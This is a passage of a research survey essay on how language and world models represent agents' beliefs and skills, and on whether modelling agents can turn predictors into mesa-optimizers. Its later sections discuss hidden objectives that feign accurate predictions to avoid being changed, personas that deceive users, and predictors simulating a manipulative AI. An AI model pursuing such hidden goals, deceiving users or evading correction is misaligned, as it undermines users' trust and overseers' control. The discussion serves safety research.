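Detecting whether Noor believes the statement is harder than detecting whether it is true, though. The statement's truth depends only on whether it names the new milk, while Noor's belief depends on that and on whether she saw the swap. If a head carried these two facts separately, a linear probe couldn't combine them, because Noor would believe a statement naming the new milk if she saw the swap and disbelieve it if she didn't. So where the probe for her belief succeeds, the network has already combined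 the facts, which makes this better evidence than most probe results. But we should also expect fewer heads to encode her belief than encode the statement's truth, even if training gave other people's beliefs no lower priority.

To test whether the model uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues added directions found by the probes to the activations of the most informative heads, then asked the model what the character believes. They did this in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character saw the change and when she didn't, and the percentage of stories for which both answers were correct.

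| Direction added | Mistral: saw | Mistral: didn't see | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: saw | DeepSeek: didn't see | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Character believes it | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Statement is false | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Character believes it and it is false | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

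Without steering, Mistral does worse than chance on false beliefs because it usually answers with the true state of the pitcher. Video generators show the same "omniscient bias". Steering along the combined direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs and nearly doubled the share of stories in which it got both versions right. In DeepSeek, the same kind of steering raised accuracy on false beliefs by 27 points, but the share with both versions right barely changed and was lower than with a random direction. Steering seems mostly to have changed how often DeepSeek gives each answer, not how well it distinguishes the two situations.

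Knowing what a person believes helps a predictor only if it can use that belief to work out what the person will do next. On false-belief stories from the same benchmark, GPT-4 chose the right belief 98% of the time but the right action only 81% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 69% and 19%. Both models are now several generations old, but the gap shows that a model can answer questions about a belief without using it to predict behaviour.

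### Looking up what a character believes

Probing shows which heads carry information about a belief, but not how the model arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. It appears to work as follows:

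1. In layers 20 to 34, each character and object carries a tag that records whether it came first or second in the story.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at the word "coffee" hold copies of Carla's tag and the cup's tag, along with the tag of the drink itself.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their tags also reach the final token. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's tag, "second".
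4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the tag "second" to fetch the word "coffee".

The researchers call this matching of stored copies a lookback. To test the last step, they took the final token's activations from another story, with the order reversed and different drinks, in which the right answer was "tea", and copied them into the original run. After layer 56, this changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the activations held the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories, because the copied activations held only the tag "first" and the first drink in the original story was beer.

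If the story says that one character can watch the other, a further lookback brings in information about the character being watched. Prakash and colleagues located this lookback between layers 24 and 31 but are less sure what information it retrieves. They found similar mechanisms in two other models. Each experiment used 80 stories for which the model had answered correctly, so the results show how the model succeeds but not how often.

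Most of this mechanism tracks which things go together. It uses Carla's name as part of an address, and a similar lookup could find the contents of a cup on the second shelf. Only the visibility lookback concerns what someone is in a position to know.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, reached a similar conclusion using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." They looked for the smallest set of directions that changes the model's answer when swapped between two runs. One set encodes the colour without marking it as a belief. Directions found by swapping beliefs changed answers about reality 89% to 95% as strongly. The model separates belief from reality at the question, where other directions determine which colour it reads out.

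Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed tests that required them to infer a character's belief from what the text says the character saw, while three with about 7 billion succeeded. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smaller models, was 87% accurate, but its accuracy varied by 28 points depending on which event came last, so it was partly repeating the most recent colour.

Abilities appear in a similar order during training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested two families of models at several stages of training. The models generally learned to track the situation in a story before they could pass false-belief tests. Both results count against the idea that limited compute makes a model prioritise representing minds, since the ability to track beliefs appears late in training and only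 in larger models. They don't refute it, because false beliefs may matter too rarely in text for tracking them to reduce loss much, and inferring them takes several steps.

### Models that also watch video

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the probing on language models that accept video. It uses animations of a small grid with three rooms and two characters, in which a closed door blocks a character's view. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many attention heads, from the middle layers to the last, could distinguish correct from incorrect accounts of a character's beliefs. But the model also received written descriptions with the videos, so it may have inferred the beliefs from the text.

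In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed a model first-person recordings of real activities, without descriptions, and asked about the camera wearer's goal, belief or next action. They trained probes to distinguish the model's activations for correct and incorrect answers to each question. Correct and incorrect answers were easiest to separate in attention heads in the middle layers, and harder to separate in later layers. They suggest that this sensitivity in the middle layers explains why the model answered questions about goals more accurately than questions about beliefs or next actions.

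This probe detects correct answers, which a model can identify without representing anyone's goals. If the video shows a pan on a stove, a model can prefer "C wants to cook" to "C wants to repair a bicycle" by matching objects with words. Both studies also tested systems built around a language model, which could have learnt about minds from text before it processed any video. The studies therefore don't show whether a network trained only to predict video would learn the same things.

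### How fragile the results are

Small changes to a false-belief story can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Ullman showed this in 2023 with changes that make no difference to a human reader. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a later test by Sclar and co-workers, which varied who enters, leaves, speaks and moves objects, and searched for the stories that were hardest for models. GPT-4o answered 9% of these correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B answered none. Those stories were selected to cause failure and the models were released in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary stories or current models. Adults also fail some altered versions.

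Some of these failures have little to do with minds. A model that loses track of where the marble is can't work out who is wrong about its location. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separates tracking the world from reasoning about beliefs by giving models a reliable record of the state of the world. The remaining gap in belief reasoning is much smaller than earlier tests had suggested, so a low score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model represents agents poorly.

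Other errors do involve minds. In the stories Rivière and colleagues used, one character always knows where the object is. When they asked Olmo2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, about that character's knowledge, its answers still depended on what the other character knew and on whether the question used a verb such as "thinks", which leaves open whether the thought is true. A model that kept a separate record of each person's knowledge shouldn't make this mistake.

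The internal representations are also fragile, some more than others. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes representations of other people's beliefs as sensitive to wording and representations of the all-knowing view as stable. Steele and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bortoletto and colleagues, which found that representations of the true state formed in the earliest layers, while those of a character's beliefs formed only in intermediate layers. As with video, the true state is more useful to an efficient predictor, because a character's false belief matters only when that character speaks or acts on it.

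### How good is this chess player?

Researchers can use chess records to compare a network's model of an agent with its model of objects. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained two small language models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million games that people had played online. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned only to predict the next character. The training text did not give the positions of the pieces or the strength of the players.

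Karvonen then trained two sets of linear probes. One set predicted what stood on each square of the board. The other predicted whether the player with the white pieces had an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, below 1550 or above 2050. Karvonen left out the players in between because most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900 and are hard to tell apart. As a control, Karvonen ran the same probes on networks with random weights. The table shows the best accuracy for each network, in per cent.

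| Network | Contents of a square | Player's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0 | 70.2 |

The probes on random networks measure how much can be recovered from the moves without any learning by the network. Training raised the probe's score for skill by about 20 points, so the network had learnt something about the players solely because it was useful for prediction.

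Interventions showed that the models use both kinds of information. When Karvonen erased a piece from the larger model's internal board, 92% of its next moves were legal for the board without that piece, up from about 41%. To lower the model's estimate of skill, Karvonen subtracted from its activations the average difference between games by strong players and games by weak ones. The model's win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program, fell from 70% to 12%. Over 98% of its moves were still legal, so the change hadn't just broken the model. Adding the difference hardly helped in normal games, but it raised the win rate from 17% to 43% in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the random moves looked like weak players' moves, so the model had predicted more weak moves.

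A player's skill affects every move in a game, so estimating it once helps predict many moves. A skill estimate is still a very simple model of an agent, because skill is a single quantity, like the sentiment of a review. The probes didn't test for a player's plan or what the player had overlooked.

Karvonen's two networks allow a rough test of the main claim. If tight budgets favoured agents, the smaller network should have lost less detail about the player than about the board. The 8-layer network's accuracy gain over the random networks was 3% smaller than the 16-layer network's for squares and 13% smaller for skill, so by this measure it lost more about the player. Error rates support the opposite conclusion, because they more than doubled for squares, from 0.4% to 0.9%, but rose by only a fifth for skill, from 9.5% to 11.4%. Neither comparison measures how much the information reduces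 prediction loss, and two networks are too few to establish a trend.

### What models infer about their users

People's age, education and aims affect what they write to a chatbot. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes linear probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot. The researchers applied the probes to thousands of synthetic conversations. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the probes reached 94% to 98% accuracy when the researchers first prompted the model with a question about the user. Other probes, which the researchers used to steer the model's replies, reached 91% to 96%.

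*How High Is 0.6?* then trained a simple classifier on the words and short character sequences in the conversations, without any language model:

| User attribute | Probe on the model | Classifier on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The wording alone reveals almost everything the probes found. The user model therefore fails Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for a learned representation, which Karvonen's board representation passes. The language model may still represent its users, but the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that it does. A better test would use conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

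Facts about users are harder to infer from real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to infer them from what users had written. It did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. For education it scored 33, while always guessing the most common group scored 60. Probes on smaller Gemma and Llama models did somewhat better and generally beat the simple baselines in some of the later layers. A model can therefore contain information about its user that it wouldn't report when asked, although the probe results and Kimi's answers come from different models.

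*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 user attributes in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compresses each model's internal state into a "user vector", from which probes can read the attributes almost as well as from the full state. These attributes can evidently be represented compactly. But attributes such as age and education only describe what sort of person is writing. For the question about agent models, it would be more useful to know whether the model represents what the user is trying to do and has misunderstood.

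### Beliefs, photographs and code

Language models represent paintings, cities and computer programs as well as minds, so showing that they represent minds isn't enough to support the hypothesis. The best evidence comes from studies that compare beliefs with something similar that involves no mind.

A photograph, like a belief, can become outdated. A photograph of a food truck on Elm Avenue still shows Elm Avenue after the owner drives the truck to Juniper Lane. In people, one brain region responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and many researchers take this as a sign that the brain has machinery dedicated to reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues looked for an equivalent in Qwen2.5-14B by comparing stories about beliefs with stories about photographs and with short Python programs. In Python, writing `b = a.copy()` makes *b* keep the old values when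 *a* changes, while `b = a` makes *b* change too.

The study measured how much the output of each of the model's 1,920 attention heads pushed the answer toward the old or the current value. Largely the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs had a correlation of 0.90 with the pattern for code and 0.76 with that for photographs. These heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, detect that something no longer matches the world. Another group of heads in later layers then retrieves the answer.

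The researchers also steered 22 of the heads that mattered for beliefs, using directions they had estimated from each task. The table shows each direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

| Direction estimated from | On belief questions | On photograph questions | On code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 68 | 36 |
| Photographs | 111 | 100 | 39 |
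| Code | 75 | 23 | 100 |

A direction taken from the photograph task changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the one taken from the belief task. Code was the most distinctive of the three tasks. The stories used only three templates, and there could still be other mechanisms that deal only with beliefs. The results also don't cover goals and desires, which may have no obvious counterpart to the photograph.

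Other non-mental contexts give a similar result. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave three models of about 3 billion parameters sentences in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, the past or someone's belief. Four or fewer directions in the activations were enough to control which colour the model chose. Directions trained on one kind of context also controlled the others, with transfer scores of 0.71 to 0.89 across the models, and belief behaved like the other contexts. Models of this size can evidently keep a stated belief separate from reality, even though those in the companion study couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character had seen.

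Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, started from the opposite end and searched for units that respond differently to minds. They compared activations for stories about mental states with those for controls such as an out-of-date bus timetable, then set the most responsive units to zero in 20 language models. Accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks fell, and by more than when they removed the same number of unresponsive units. But removing the units had a similar effect on tests of tracking objects in a story. Even units that the researchers had selected for their response to minds seem to do more general work. (They never removed more than 1% of a model's units, but that was a limit they had set in advance and doesn't measure how much of a model is devoted to minds.)

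A model that can already keep a painting's contents separate from the facts needs little more to represent a false belief that the text states outright, because it can use the same mechanism for both. The shared planner in the maze has a similar benefit, but here agents share the mechanism with paintings and Python lists. The experiments can't show which kind of text led training to build the mechanism. It might have arisen from stories about mistaken people and then proved useful for code, or the other way round.

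Testing the hypothesis directly would require counting the features that represent agents and those that represent places, times or objects in the same model, then comparing the size of each group with how much it reduces the loss. None of the studies described here includes such a count. The closest is Templeton and colleagues' comparison of dictionary entries for animals and inanimate things, which didn't cover goals or beliefs.

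Even a careful count of the directions used for agents and for objects would be hard to interpret, because these experiments found that some directions serve both. A direction that separates old information from current information helps the model with Noor's belief about the milk, the photograph of the food truck and the copied Python list. Researchers could instead remove that direction and measure how much worse the model predicts text about people and text about everything else.

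## Whether modelling agents can turn a predictor into an optimizer

If a pedestrian works out the quickest way round a closed street, a world model can predict her route by working it out too. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, suggest that a model able to reason about people's optimizing could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing.

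Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Training is a search through possible parameters. If it produces a model that is itself an optimizer, they call that model a mesa-optimizer. The model's objective can differ from the one that training rewarded. Suppose a learner is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. It might learn to seek red things, and would then walk past a blue door to reach a red box.

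Not every agent is an optimizer in this sense. A program that looks up routes in stored tables can behave exactly like one that plans them, but it doesn't search.

The argument about modelling people takes up only two short paragraphs in Hubinger and colleagues' longer list of conditions that favour mesa-optimizers. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The model represents people as optimizers, with goals that they act on.
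2. It predicts them by running a search like theirs.
3. The search becomes available for purposes other than predicting people.
4. The search comes to steer the model's outputs toward an objective.

A predictor could develop some parts of an optimizer without becoming one. The belief probes and estimates of chess skill described earlier show that networks represent some facts about people, but not that the networks search. The maze planner does search, but only to predict the next move of someone whose destination it has inferred. Hubinger and colleagues add that modelling people may help even when a task doesn't mention them, because people produced so much of the training data.

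### When internal search pays

Hubinger and colleagues also give a more general reason for a model to search, which they put into a formula. They measure optimization in bits, counting how many times a search halves the set of possibilities, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Suppose a model has to do well in *N* environments that each need a completely different policy, and training can supply *P* bits of optimization in total. Building a model that can do *x* bits of search in each environment uses up *f*(*x*) of them. Training divides the rest among the environments to tune the model's fixed responses. The best amount of search is then

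$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad P - f(x) \ge 0$$

If *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = 50*x*, each bit of search requires 50 bits of training, so the model can have at most 20 bits of search.

| Number of environments | Bits per environment from tuning alone | Bits per environment from search alone | Best *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | any amount |
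| 100 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Fixed responses do far better than search when there are only 10 environments. With 100, training can't tune the responses well enough to each environment, while the search remains fully effective in all of them.

The best amount of search jumps from none to the maximum because each extra bit adds the same penalty. If each extra bit adds a larger penalty than the last, as with *f*(*x*) = 2.5*x*², the best amount rises gradually, from 2 bits at *N* = 10 to 10 bits at *N* = 50 and 20 bits at *N* = 100.

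Hubinger and colleagues don't link the formula to their argument about people, but modelling people could plausibly lower *f*(*x*). If learning to predict pedestrians has already led a model to build half of what a general search needs, each further bit of search might take 25 bits instead of 50. Search would then become worthwhile above 25 environments.

They call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful one for a world model is that the environments have nothing in common. A rule such as "people walk round puddles" helps on every street, so the model doesn't have to relearn it for each one. The more such rules there are, the fewer separate environments the model effectively faces, and the weaker the case for search.

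Training also has to be able to produce a model that searches. It improves a model through small changes that each lower the loss, and a partial search algorithm may not lower the loss. Predicting people could make it easier for search to develop gradually, since even a crude guess at where someone is heading improves some predictions.

### Short models and fast models

Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that training that favours short programs makes mesa-optimizers more likely, and that training that penalises computing time makes them less likely, because a search like the maze planner can be short to describe but slow to run. In their example of a single long maze, listing every turn takes more bits than describing a general method for solving mazes, so training that strongly favours short programs might produce a solver for all mazes from only one. Training that penalises computing time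 would instead find the useful rules during training and store them in the model.

Among compute-efficient models, those that must be small but can take many steps per prediction are therefore the most likely to be mesa-optimizers.

A search with a short description can still need many parameters. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per prediction, so a search that repeats one operation ten times needs ten copies of it in different layers, whereas a looped network can reuse one copy. The ordinary transformer resembles an electronic circuit, in which every operation needs its own component. Hubinger and colleagues offer the "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. If the conjecture is right, looped world models are more likely to contain mesa-optimizers than ordinary networks of the same size. Memory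 also makes search easier, because a model that can store intermediate results has more time to finish.

With *f*(*x*) = 50*x*, the budget *P* affects how much search the model can use but not whether search helps. The budget can also determine whether search helps if building any search at all requires many bits up front. Suppose it requires 600 bits and there are 100 environments. With a budget of 1,000 bits, the model then gets 8 bits of search, compared with 10 bits from tuning alone. With 2,000 bits, it gets 28 from search, compared with 20 from tuning alone. Training on little compute, which limits the budget, might therefore prevent a mesa-optimizer that a longer run would produce.

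All of this is theory. Nobody has trained world models under separate limits on parameters, steps and training compute and checked which ones search.

### Look-ahead in trained networks

Some of the best evidence that networks learn to look ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network was trained to play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied this network, which has 109 million parameters and chooses a move from a single board position without an external search. Jenner and co-workers had earlier found that the network takes account of the player's move after the one it is choosing. In some puzzles, one attention head carries information from that later move's destination square to the first move's destination square.

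Cruz extended the method to longer sequences. For each puzzle, the researchers altered one or two pieces so that the best move changed. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into a run on the original board and measured how much less likely the right move became. The square of the fifth move (counting both players' moves) mattered in most types of puzzle, strongly in some and barely in others. The seventh move seems to be near the limit, since a probe predicted its square poorly, though better than a probe on a random network did.

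The network also represents alternative lines of play. In 609 puzzles with more than one promising line, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to another. This is closer to search than recalling a single memorised sequence would be, but it doesn't show how the network scores the lines.

The evidence was weaker for the opponent's moves. When the opponent's reply went to a different square from the network's own moves, patching that square had no significant direct effect on the network's choice, although probes suggested that the network contained information about the reply. Even a network that looks ahead may therefore rely more directly on its own future moves than on the other player's. Most of the puzzles were also ones that Leela solves but that are difficult for weaker networks, so the results provide little evidence about how often Leela looks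 ahead in ordinary positions.

Leela's training rewards good moves, and looking ahead clearly helps to find them. The same is true of networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, which researchers have also probed for signs of planning. The argument about world models depends more on whether training on prediction alone also leads networks to look ahead.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that had also been trained as an assistant. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

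Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. A model counts as planning if an internal feature promotes a later word, and suppressing that feature early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between and removes the later word. By this test, the small model Gemma-2-2B didn't plan the same couplet. It completed the line with "habit", but the features for that word affected the output only when the model was about to produce it.

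The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Python counts from zero, so code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element uses the index "1". Asked to write such code, the model represented the "1" before it wrote the comma leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The version trained only to predict text also planned, but less successfully than the version trained to follow instructions. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refined an ability the model had already learned from predicting text.

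Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for planned rhymes in three families of language models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the end of the first line could predict the rhyme the model would later use. But copying in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme substantially changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where copying at the best layer switched 63% of completions to the new rhyme. The other models still relied on the last word of the first line, and seem not to use the information the probe found.

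These experiments show only modest planning. Representing a word a few places ahead is much simpler than searching through many possible plans for the one that best serves an objective. The experiments are still relevant to predicting people, because a poet may well choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. A model that predicts the poet by choosing the rhyme early has reproduced a small part of the poet's planning. A stronger test would be to check whether a chess network trained only to predict human moves, such as Karvonen's, looks ahead in the way Leela does.

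### What the search is for

A broader argument for expecting mesa-optimizers in world models doesn't depend on modelling people. Training can't reward a world model directly, only an output such as the next part of a surveillance video. From the beginning, it therefore builds rules that turn a crude world model into passable output, and over time these rules might develop into general problem-solving. An optimizer that worked out the details of a scene as needed could be much simpler than a model that stored them all. Optimizers with many different objectives could do this, while only about one detailed model would fit the scene.

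The argument's weak point is that the optimizer would have little information to work with. Training draws on every clip in the dataset, but a model making a prediction has only the current clip and what it has stored. It could work out a detour from a few seconds of video, but not how long the lights at that junction usually stay red. Search can therefore replace only the knowledge that a model can derive, and much of what helps to predict what happens on a street has to be remembered. It is also unclear whether simple rules would ever develop into general problem-solving.

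Byrnes (2021) argues in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that mesa-optimizers in predictors are hard to avoid but not dangerous in themselves. A predictor might score several interpretations of a blurry shape and keep the best, which technically makes it a mesa-optimizer. If the score is a poor guide to accuracy, the predictor will make bad predictions on unfamiliar data until further training corrects them.

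For Byrnes, the danger depends on whether a predictor takes any computing steps because of their expected effects on the outside world. He calls processing that includes such steps "4th-wall-breaking". In "within-universe processing", the reasons for every step would be the same if the computer were sealed in a bunker at the bottom of the sea. Byrnes argues that training on fixed data does not push a predictor toward 4th-wall-breaking processing. The next word of a book already exists when the model guesses it, so a model that began to influence the world a little would not predict that word any better. He calls this a low-confidence hunch, but is more confident that a model limited to within-universe processing would be harmless.

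The argument is weaker when people act on a model's predictions and then train it on the results. In Byrnes's example, investors secretly watch a model's share price forecasts. They buy when it forecasts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it forecasts a fall. Its forecasts of rises come true more often as a result, so it drifts toward never forecasting a fall. A delivery robot could have the same problem if it slows down whenever its world model expects a pedestrian to cross. If the pedestrian crosses because the robot slowed, the data will confirm the prediction. Byrnes suggests giving the model information about the resulting actions, information that most world models in reinforcement learning already receive.

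A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that a model could acquire aims in the real world because such a model was simpler, even if the aims didn't improve its predictions. Byrnes replied that a model with no ability to plan in the real world should be simpler still. The commenter thought planning required little beyond abilities that prediction needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. Detailed agent models make this objection stronger. A model that plans routes on behalf of pedestrians already has much of what it would need to plan for its own aims, so a model that can't plan in the real world may not be simpler.

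Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, accept that a model which imitates people may contain a planning routine, but deny that the routine would take over. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do. If the model is predicting a manager who wants to manufacture computers, the routine might produce a series of emails and payments, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. The routine would affect the world by itself only if its inputs described the memory of the machine running it as the thing to act on, and predicting the manager doesn't require such inputs.

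They also doubt that a hidden objective would survive training. Suppose part of a network pursues its own goal and approves accurate predictions only to avoid being changed. During training, its approval contributes nothing that a constant signal wouldn't, so training should replace it with the constant or use its parameters for something more useful. Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive. It also applies only to the part that pursues the goal, not to the planner, which is useful whenever the model has to predict someone who plans. On this view, the most plausible outcome is a predictor that contains a search but has no overall objective.

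There is a proven link between agents and world models, but it runs the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as *n* successive sub-goals, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can observe how it chooses between goals can estimate the probability *p* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

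$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 with 51 sub-goals and 0.05 with 201. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception, because its choices may contain no information about these probabilities.

A theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that a capable agent must contain a world model, at least in the simple environments the theorem covers, where the agent can observe everything and the rules never change. But a world model can be capable without containing an agent. A table of the environment's transition probabilities would be a perfect world model and wouldn't pursue any goal. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

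### Simulated characters

Chatbot developers turn predictors into agents on purpose. They train a language model to predict text, then train it further on conversations to respond as a helpful assistant, a stage known as post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the assistant's behaviour comes mainly from the model's ability to simulate people. While learning to predict text, the model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant.

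Marks and colleagues call the simulation of characters a kind of "meta-agency" because the same machinery works with many different goals and beliefs. They think training is likely to reuse this machinery to pursue goals, because that is simpler than building a new way to do so. The reused machinery isn't necessarily a search, however, and the resulting goals belong to the simulated character.

Marks and colleagues cite as evidence the odd ways in which training on a narrow task can generalise. A model trained to write insecure code when nobody asked for it may begin to express a wish to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training changes the model's estimate of the Assistant's character, since writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues also cite Templeton and colleagues'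 finding that strengthening features that are active when people in ordinary text are secretive or sarcastic makes the Assistant behave that way.

They leave open whether all of a chatbot's agency comes from the character. In what they call the operating-system view, the underlying model only runs the simulation and has no goals. The opposite view compares the model to a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. A third possibility, between these two, is that a simple mechanism chooses which character to simulate. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject came up, and the system would then deceive its users even though neither character lied.

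One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect text outside its own replies. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask for a harmless calculation about dice, and on tails, for help poisoning a city. The model had to continue the user's message rather than write the Assistant's reply, and it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while the model without post-training typically chose each side about half the time.

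The post-trained model is therefore no longer a pure predictor of text. The result could mean that the model has a goal of its own, or that the Assistant's traits generally tend to leak into whatever the model writes. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly continue text much as purely predictive models do, which counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. Marks and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, and think that much more post-training could teach models to pursue goals without drawing on any character. Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour without human examples, as it has in programs that learn chess and Go.

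### Predicting dangerous agents

A model with no objective of its own can still produce the output of something that has one. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider using powerful language models purely as predictors, for instance by asking for the text of a future research paper. They think any model good enough to be useful in this way must do some optimization, because it has to predict people, who optimize. They also think diminishing returns will probably lead such a model to simulate a writer's surroundings in more detail than distant parts of the world. This is close to the claim that efficient predictors model agents in disproportionate detail, but they didn't measure the effect.

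Their main worry is that the most likely author of a very impressive text may be an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was probably the work of great human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. To use invented numbers, suppose a predictor initially assigns a 99% probability that a person wrote a given paper and 1% that an AI did. A person has a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem the paper describes, and an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the prompt states that the paper solves the problem, the probability that an AI wrote it rises from 1% to about 91%.

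If the predictor also assigns some probability to such an AI manipulating its readers, the paper it predicts may be manipulative. This is a risk even if the predictor isn't especially capable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares it to a person of ordinary intelligence who is doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence, and whose advice nobody should trust. A more detailed agent model would make the imitation more accurate, which is part of the danger here.

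In answer to a related argument, Cohen and Hutter argue that a model imitating a human author writing about a superintelligence will produce a human's idea of the superintelligence's plans, and no human knows how to take over the world. This suggests a limit to the danger when the predicted author is a person, but it is less reassuring if the model attributes the text to an actual AI and has learnt from enough AI-written text to predict what one would write.

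*Conditioning Predictive Models* nevertheless regards prediction as the easiest goal to train into a powerful model. Once a model has a good representation of the world, telling it to output the most likely observation takes very few extra bits, so a model that pursued some other goal and predicted well only to get through training would not be much simpler. A goal such as satisfying human preferences takes many more bits to specify. Prediction loses some of this advantage if the model also has to store a complicated account of how its training data were collected, so the paper suggests collecting the data as simply as possible. To avoid predicting dangerous AIs, it proposes asking only for people's work, in circumstances where a powerful AI is unlikely to have been involved.
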